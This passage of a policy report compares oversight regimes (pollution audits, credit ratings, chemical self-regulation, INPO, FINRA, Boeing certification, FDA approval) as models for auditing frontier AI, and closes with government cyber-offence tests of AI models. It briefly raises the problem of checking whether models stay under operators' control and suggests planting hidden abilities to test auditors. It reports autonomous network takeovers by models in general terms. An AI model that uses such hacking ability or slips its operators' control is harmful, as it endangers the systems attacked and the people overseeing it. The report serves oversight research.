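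Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audit, plants under the new arrangement also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings.

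The cuts in pollution came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits only where a bad result was likely to bring a penalty. An AI company that faces no penalty for a bad audit, as under the Joint Commitment, might not respond at all.

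The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that step. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

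### Who pays for a bond rating

Nobody has run a similar trial on credit rating agencies, but a change in how one agency charged for its work comes fairly close. The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. They switched to charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, around when cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A published AI rating would be just as easy to share, so it would be hard to fund by charging readers.

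Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while it was the only one charging issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why the gap closed.

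Ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered an issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

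*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies got better at predicting default after issuers began paying them, relative to agencies still paid by investors. It attributes the improvement to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. Both studies could be right, since an issuer that pays may get a more generous rating and also give the agency more information.

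This is an argument for making AI auditors' access independent of who pays them. The Gujarat auditors could enter and test the plants even though the plants had neither chosen nor paid them. A law could give AI auditors similar access.

Comparisons of present-day agencies suggest that who pays an agency is only one of several influences on its ratings. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often, which would be useful for a product that changes as quickly as an AI model.

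### More competition between raters

Moody's and S&P had dominated corporate bond ratings for decades when Fitch began to take a larger share. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded to the competition. They calculated Fitch's market share from about 1.1 million bond ratings between 1995 and 2006.

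Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and explained less of the variation in bond prices. A Fitch share one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher was associated with a one-step higher rating for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine after further adjustments for differences between companies, and to one in 17 for individual bonds.

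S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies with low ("speculative") ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with high ("investment-grade") ratings. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, and so gave agencies less reason to protect theirs. Rating shopping doesn't explain the result well, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all US public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays.

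Later work casts doubt on the finding. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but controlled for hidden differences between industries, and found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study of insurance companies in which a second rater's arrival improved ratings.

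The evidence that issuers' payments push ratings up is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition does. This evidence doesn't settle whether AI should have one rating body or several.

### Self-regulation without sanctions

The US chemical industry tried to regulate itself without outside raters. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls later showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a single company could do little to restore its reputation.

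In October 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no required cuts in pollution. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the results. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

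King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions that facilities must report to the US government by how dangerous each chemical was, and compared facilities of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined tended to be large, well known, and dirtier than others in their sector. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. In a later account, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business, King says members cut their emissions more slowly.

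Emissions fell across the industry in this period, so its leaders could point to real progress. But Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Membership may even have reduced public pressure by making careless companies look careful.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes the comparison less reliable than a randomised trial. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant studied. Their result was no more favourable to the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and King and Lenox's among those that found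 voluntary programmes counter-productive. They also cite two favourable studies, but these examined a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, not by industry.

Responsible Care has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that the programme reduced accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. A likely reason is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Self-regulation by AI companies may similarly work better against the theft of a model than against its use to harm strangers.

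The association later added outside verification and a way to discipline members. Third-party certification became compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King reports signs that the changes helped, because members became more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also says his research with Lenox helped bring about the changes, so he has some stake in their success. His evidence doesn't separate the effect of discipline from that of other changes made in the same years.

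King concludes that self-regulation works best with impartial checks and a direct way to punish members that break the rules. Antitrust law can make such punishment risky for an industry association, as it could for SAFA. According to King, effective programmes have therefore used pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members.

### Film and video-game ratings

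American film and video-game ratings show that a voluntary system can change what businesses do. No federal law stops a shop from selling a violent game to a child, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on such sales. The industries' own rating bodies say which products are unsuitable for younger children, and shops and cinemas decide whether to turn those children away.

From 2000, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, tested whether they did. It sent 13- to 16-year-olds to shops and cinemas without a parent to try to buy restricted products. The table shows how often they succeeded in the first survey of each product and in the survey that the FTC published in 2013.

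| Product | First survey | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Video games rated Mature (17 and over) | 85% (2000) | 13% |
| Cinema tickets for R-rated films | 46% (2000) | 24% |
| R-rated films on DVD | 81% (2003) | 30% |
| Music CDs with a parental advisory label | 85% (2000) | 47% |

The surveys measured whether sellers followed the ratings and did not test the ratings' accuracy. They also had no comparison group, so they can't show why sales to children fell. The industries were under pressure throughout, since the FTC kept publishing the results and several states tried to ban sales of violent games to minors.

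Films and games are also unusually easy to rate. Film raters watch the finished film, which does not change afterwards. Game publishers send the Entertainment Software Rating Board a completed questionnaire and footage of the strongest material, and if they leave something out, players usually find it. In 2005 players unlocked a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board changed the rating from Mature to Adults Only, and large retailers took the game off their shelves.

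Mistakes also do little harm. If the board rates a game too leniently, some children see scenes that their parents would have forbidden, and the board can correct the rating. Most importantly, the businesses that enforce the rating are separate from those that made the product. A large shop loses little by refusing to sell one game to a 14-year-old, and it may lose more if the sale angers the child's parents. Warning labels on music had less effect, perhaps because record companies decided which albums to label and the label gave no minimum age.

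### What carries over to AI

The table compares these industries with frontier AI on three features that affect how well a rating system can work.

| Rated product or company | How soon a mistake comes to light | How much it changes | Who can rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | Within weeks, through a second measurement | Emissions vary, but the same instruments work | Dozens of audit firms |
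| Corporate bonds | Often years, through defaults | Usually slowly | Three main agencies |
| Chemical companies | Within a year or so, through public emissions reports | Usually slowly | The companies themselves, at first |
| Video games | Usually soon after sale | Little, when sold on disc | One industry board |
| Frontier AI models | Possibly never, if nobody misuses the model | Sometimes weekly | A few specialist groups |

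The Gujarat findings on choosing and paying auditors should carry over to AI best, because they depend on auditors' wish to be hired again, which has little to do with pollution. Random assignment is harder with few auditors, though, and the trial used dozens of audit firms. If AI had only three qualified auditors, each would soon have examined every large developer and might want to stay on good terms with all of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn how a client works. This would suit AI, since auditors have to learn a company's systems before they can test them well.

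Re-checking an auditor's work is harder for AI models than for chimney emissions. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two honest teams can get very different results from the same model because one is better at eliciting its abilities. If a second team finds a dangerous ability that the first missed, the first team's test was too weak, whereas finding less may only mean that the second team was the weaker tester. A regulator could therefore reasonably penalise auditors for missing abilities that others found in the same version of a model, but not for finding more than others did.

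Duflo and colleagues mention another method, from a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, which is to secretly change the thing being inspected and see whether the inspector reports the change. For AI, a regulator could have a developer train a hidden ability into a test copy of a model and see which auditors found it. The developer would have to keep the secret, and a planted ability might be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

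Bond raters build their reputations on far more evidence than AI raters are likely to have. In Becker and Milbourn's data, about 1 percent of the yearly observations on companies ended in default within three years, which gave them nearly 200 defaults against which to check S&P's ratings. Suppose an AI rater passes 100 models and none causes a disaster. If every model carried the same independent 3 percent risk, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Even a perfect record over 100 models therefore could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of one disaster for every 34 models passed. King and Lenox similarly left accidents out of their measure of environmental performance because accidents were too rare to be very informative about a company.

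Becker and Milbourn's findings on competition are harder to apply to AI models. Moody's and S&P can rate a corporate bond without the issuer's help because large companies publish detailed accounts. But issuers of complex products built from mortgages and other loans can avoid a rating by withholding information. An unreleased AI model is more like those products, because nobody outside the company can test it without permission. After release, outsiders can test the public version, but usually not the version without safeguards or the models a company keeps for its own use.

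The early Responsible Care programme closely resembles the Joint Commitment, which also has broad requirements and no penalties. The Joint Commitment promises outside auditors from the start, and its six companies can watch each other more easily than Responsible Care's 160 could. But King and Lenox could detect the chemical industry's slow progress only because the law required every large facility to report its emissions publicly, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. AI companies have no comparable duty to publish standard figures on dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for much longer.

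Video-game ratings depend on shops to enforce them, but most frontier developers sell access to their models directly. Cloud providers, insurers and large business customers could enforce ratings instead, but some cloud providers build frontier models themselves or own shares in companies that do, so they have more reason than shops to ignore a bad rating. No seller can enforce a rating on a model whose weights are already public.

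## Case histories of industry self-policing and government approval

Where a single failure can kill hundreds of people, most of the evidence on oversight comes from case histories, which support weaker conclusions than the studies of auditors and bond raters. Nobody has run a trial that assigned different kinds of inspectors to different nuclear plants or airliners, so the histories have no comparison group. There are also few cases, and people tend to pick the famous ones, knowing how they ended. If reactors became safer after their owners set up an inspection body, the inspections may have been the cause, but so may changes to federal rules at about the same time. Case histories are more useful for learning who noticed a danger, whom they told and what happened next.

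| | Nuclear power | Brokerage | Aircraft | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the expertise | The utilities, which lend staff to the inspection body | FINRA's examiners | Mostly Boeing | Drug companies run the trials; government scientists review them |
| Who paid | The utilities | The brokerages | Boeing, for the work it did on the regulator's behalf | Drug companies and taxpayers |
| What backed the verdict | Pressure from peers, insurance and a federal licence | Federal law | A federal certificate | A ban on selling unapproved drugs |

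### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and told the industry to police itself. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects and grades their plants. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known book on INPO, refers to the utilities' motive. One careless operator could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

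The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described its inspections. About 20 people inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks on site watching crews at work and in simulators. INPO discourages checklists because it doesn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

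INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals all the grades. Anyone whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. When the oil spill commission reported, about 40 percent of grades were 1s and 10 to 15 percent were 3s or 4s. INPO had not given a 5, which triggers a shutdown, since the late 1980s. The public doesn't see the grades, and at the conference dinner INPO names only the plants that earned a 1.

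A poor grade also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. It expects the plants it covers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and its board would quickly discuss dropping a utility that left INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, requires plants to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident. Only this insurer currently sells that cover, so a utility that lost it would struggle to keep its licence.

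INPO matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. In an account of its work published by the NRC, INPO reports a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including those on loan. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the chief executives of member companies, and outsiders sit only on an advisory council. This makes INPO formally less independent than FINRA, whose board has had a public majority.

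INPO has nonetheless acted against a member. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. Unsatisfied with the company's response, INPO scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission regards this as the moment INPO gained its authority. But the shutdown order came from the federal regulator, more than two years after INPO's first warnings.

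INPO is considered a success because of the industry's later record. The commission credits it with helping plants reduce automatic emergency shutdowns, and reports that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. No US commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. When no events occur in n trials, a standard rule of thumb rules out only rates above 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Here, that limit is one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years across 100 reactors.

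Emergency shutdowns are frequent enough that the fall in their number is better evidence, but it doesn't isolate INPO's contribution, because utilities also had a commercial reason to run their plants well. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive's estimate that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI developer gets no comparable saving from discovering that its model could help someone make a pathogen.

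Self-policing did not prevent a near miss at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant where boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel by 2002. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an account of the official review, concludes that the damage was preventable and that the owner, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up on earlier experience. Government inspectors had also misjudged the plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how serious the corrosion was.

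In a confidential report, INPO blamed the owner of Davis-Besse for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned of the report only because someone leaked it to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that plant staff will speak frankly only if outsiders can't use what they say. The secrecy is less dangerous because the NRC also inspects plants itself. INPO also accepts a duty to make sure the NRC hears of any breach of federal rules that a utility has not reported.

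### Whether INPO would work without the NRC

SAFA would have no government supervisor, whereas INPO's history suggests that its success depends a good deal on the NRC. The NRC's insurance rule gives INPO's grades much of their force, and the NRC shut Peach Bottom when INPO's letters had not been enough.

An industry's shared reputation is not a reliable safeguard, because companies can protect it without becoming safer. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that after the chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme, an accident at one company did less damage to the share prices of others, even though the programme had not improved its members' performance.

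The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it, and gave two examples of voluntary schemes that failed without such oversight. In 2004 the SEC left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks, and in 2008 its chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities managed toxic coal ash under their own voluntary plan until 2008, when a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. The commission chose these examples as cautionary tales, so they don't show how often such schemes fail.

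INPO may soon have to manage with a weaker regulator. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff. Participants were alarmed by the president's removal of a commissioner, the loss of experienced staff, and an official's instruction to "rubber-stamp" designs that another department had already approved. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer inspections. He told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

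Newcomers have also been slow to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had entered INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The utilities founded INPO after an accident that frightened all of them, and a start-up without that experience may see only the burden of membership. An AI body could have the same trouble recruiting companies that enter the industry after its founders have agreed on the rules.

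INPO's founders had other advantages that AI companies lack. Utilities mostly served separate regions and used a small number of known reactor designs, so they could lend one another engineers without revealing much of commercial value. The oil spill commission expected trade secrets and more varied technology to make an equivalent for oil companies harder to set up. AI developers resemble oil companies in this respect, and they compete with each other more directly. If one sent its best engineers to inspect a rival's models for two weeks, they would return with knowledge very valuable to their employer.

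### FINRA and repeat offenders

Unlike INPO, FINRA can bar people from the securities industry, and the evidence on how well this works comes from its public records. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) collected the records of about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. FINRA sorts the entries in these records into 23 categories. The economists counted six of them as misconduct, including criminal offences and complaints resolved in the customer's favour.

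About one adviser in 13 had a record of misconduct, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Employers were fairly strict, and almost half of the advisers with new misconduct left their jobs by the following year. But 44 percent of those advisers found another job in the industry within a year. So of every 100 offenders, roughly 50 stayed at their firms and 22 moved to new ones, leaving about 72 in the industry.

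The firms that hired these advisers tended to employ other offenders already. At some firms more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. These records are public, but Egan and colleagues suggest that many customers don't know they exist or can't interpret them. They found more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary investors and in counties with older and less educated residents. A published AI safety rating might have as little effect on the general public, though a bank choosing a model for all its staff would be more likely to read it.

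These findings don't show that a government agency would have done better. The pattern was similar among advisers registered with the SEC, although most of them were also registered with FINRA. The records cover only misconduct that somebody discovered, so they can't show how much FINRA missed.

Two official reviews from 2009 describe failures of detection. A special committee of the board of FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 about the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud eventually reached about $7 billion. Staff hesitated partly because they were unsure whether the offshore bank certificates of deposit he sold counted as securities. An examiner of AI models with a fixed list of risks could hesitate in the same way over a danger that did not clearly fit the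 list. The other review, by the SEC's inspector general, found that the SEC, the government agency that supervises FINRA, had received six substantive complaints over 16 years about Bernard Madoff's larger fraud and had never uncovered it.

### Boeing and delegated certification

No new airliner may carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, and it delegates part of the work to manufacturers under a programme required by Congress, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing pays some of its own employees to check its designs on the FAA's behalf.

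Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software Boeing had added to adjust how the new model handled. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (summarised in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee's preliminary findings had already pointed to production pressure on Boeing's staff and conflicts of interest among those who acted for the FAA.

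Boeing's most damaging omission was its failure to label the MCAS software safety-critical. The committee said Boeing played down the fact that MCAS was a new system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, Good Morning America reported. The investigators also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. A regulator that delegates has to decide which parts to check itself, and the FAA based that decision partly on what Boeing told it.

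The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". But an expert review found the certification process effective, and the committee's senior Republican said the review disproved the idea that the process needed rebuilding from scratch, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. Some form of delegation had existed for decades, during which fatal airline crashes became very rare in the United States. That record is a reason to keep some delegation, but it is weak evidence that a new system is safe when the manufacturer has described its dangers incompletely.

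In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened delegation without ending it:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it.
- Managers who interfere with those employees can face fines.
- Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

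The act also ordered an expert review of companies with delegated powers. In February 2024 the reviewers reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

Under the Joint Commitment, each company's own team checks its safety controls before an outside auditor does. That team is in a similar position to Boeing's representatives, except that it has no legal duty to a regulator. An auditor who relied on the team to choose which abilities to examine could repeat the FAA's mistake. Unlike Boeing's arrangement, the proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, so the evaluators' pay and promotion would not depend on the developer.

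### How drug approval works

An American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before 1962, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, could block the application without proving that the drug was harmful. She kept rejecting it as incomplete and asking for better evidence until doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

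The FDA reviews full reports of clinical studies and weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency doctors. The agency doesn't test drugs itself, and the drug company pays for the studies. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would instead have the Department of Energy test AI models. The drug system needs fewer government laboratories, but it depends on honest reporting.

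Companies have sometimes withheld evidence. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* examined 15 drugs and one device with very serious side effects. It suggests that, for ten of these products, manufacturers hid data on the harm and the FDA overlooked the danger in its first review. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. The researchers chose only products with serious side effects, so the proportion can't be generalized to all drugs.

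### User fees, deadlines and delay

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees for the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has agreed to target dates for finishing them, now ten months for most new drugs and six for priority ones. This differs from credit rating, where issuers pay the agencies that rate them, because the fee goes to a public agency and a dissatisfied company can't take its application to a rival. The industry still has some influence, since Congress must renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies each time.

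The deadlines appear to have changed decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of such research, also describes approvals bunching just before the deadlines. Reviewers short of time may settle doubts in the company's favour. But drugs that are hard to evaluate may also take longer to review and carry more risk, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations by assigning deadlines at random.

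A company can't start selling a drug just because the FDA misses its review deadline. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law is weaker on this point because it would let a developer release its model if the government's testers ran late, so AI companies would have less reason to want the testers properly staffed. In 1992, drug companies accepted user fees to fund FDA reviews largely because slow reviews were costing them sales.

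The FDA has also let companies use faster routes to approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that since 1992 more than one in ten new drugs has been approved on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour size that substitutes for an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. Most tests for dangerous AI abilities rely on a similar substitute. For example, a model's score on virology questions is used to estimate how much it would help someone in a laboratory, but the score may not reflect how much it would actually help.

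Delaying a drug's approval can also cause deaths. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year, a six-month delay for review leads to 500 deaths, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 500 expected deaths. Averting a 5 percent chance that the drug would kill 10,000 people would prevent exactly 500. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because newspapers can name the patients a bad drug harmed, but nobody can tell which patients would have lived if a drug had been approved sooner.

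In 1973 Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Critics replied that the number had started to fall before the law passed, and that it fell in other countries too.

### An "FDA for AI"

One argument for making AI developers prove safety, as drug companies must, is that they know far more about their models than any official does and so are best able to do the work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a version of this requirement called "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. The review finds that researchers are quite optimistic about adapting established safety regulation to AI. An approval rule could also create demand for better tests. After 1962, drug companies had to pay for controlled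 trials because they could not sell a new drug without them.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the United States should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but it lists several steps that officials should pursue first.

Carpenter, who co-wrote the study of deadlines, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. One reason is that the regulated product is hard to define. A drug has a fixed formula and a stated use. The more than 800 medical devices using AI that the FDA had approved by May 2024 also each have a stated use. A frontier model can do thousands of things, and its developer may change it every week. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the probabilities of the worst harms are unknown and several companies may share responsibility for a finished AI product.

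Speed is another difficulty. At its autumn 2026 pace, Google would have about 25 more models ready by the end of a ten-month review.

The statistics of a drug trial don't transfer easily to AI either. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, then by the 3/n rule the risk is below one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, provided that later patients resemble those in the trial. Testers can ask an AI model a million questions, but a person trying to build a weapon does not resemble a random user. That person will keep rewording the request until something works, and may have tools that did not exist when the testing ended.

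## Whether tests of AI models can measure the three risks

A private rating body and a government licensing office would run mostly the same tests on a model, and neither could judge it better than those tests allow. Testers can now measure hacking ability fairly well. They know much less about how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, and less still about whether it would stay under its operators' control.

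### Cyber-offence

To break into a computer system, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Testers measure these skills with puzzles, simulated networks and real software.

In a typical puzzle, called a capture-the-flag challenge, a model attacks a small target system and succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave such puzzles to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

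Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attack involves dozens of linked steps. AISI therefore also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to work through alone. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version later succeeded in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to tell much from the difference. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would succeed three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about as often. The newer version also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed, which is better evidence of improvement.

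To track progress, AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a chosen rate of success. Length means the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent success. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, which would be about sixfold growth in a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth in a year.

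The next models reached the limit of what the method could measure. Only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped how much text the model could process. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the advance, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several benchmarks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

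Most of those benchmarks measure exploit-writing. The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for such searches, so people were looking much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked software library that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit-writing was real and that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

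AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately weak route for models to find. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its true success rate could still be somewhat lower, since a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would have about a one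 in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

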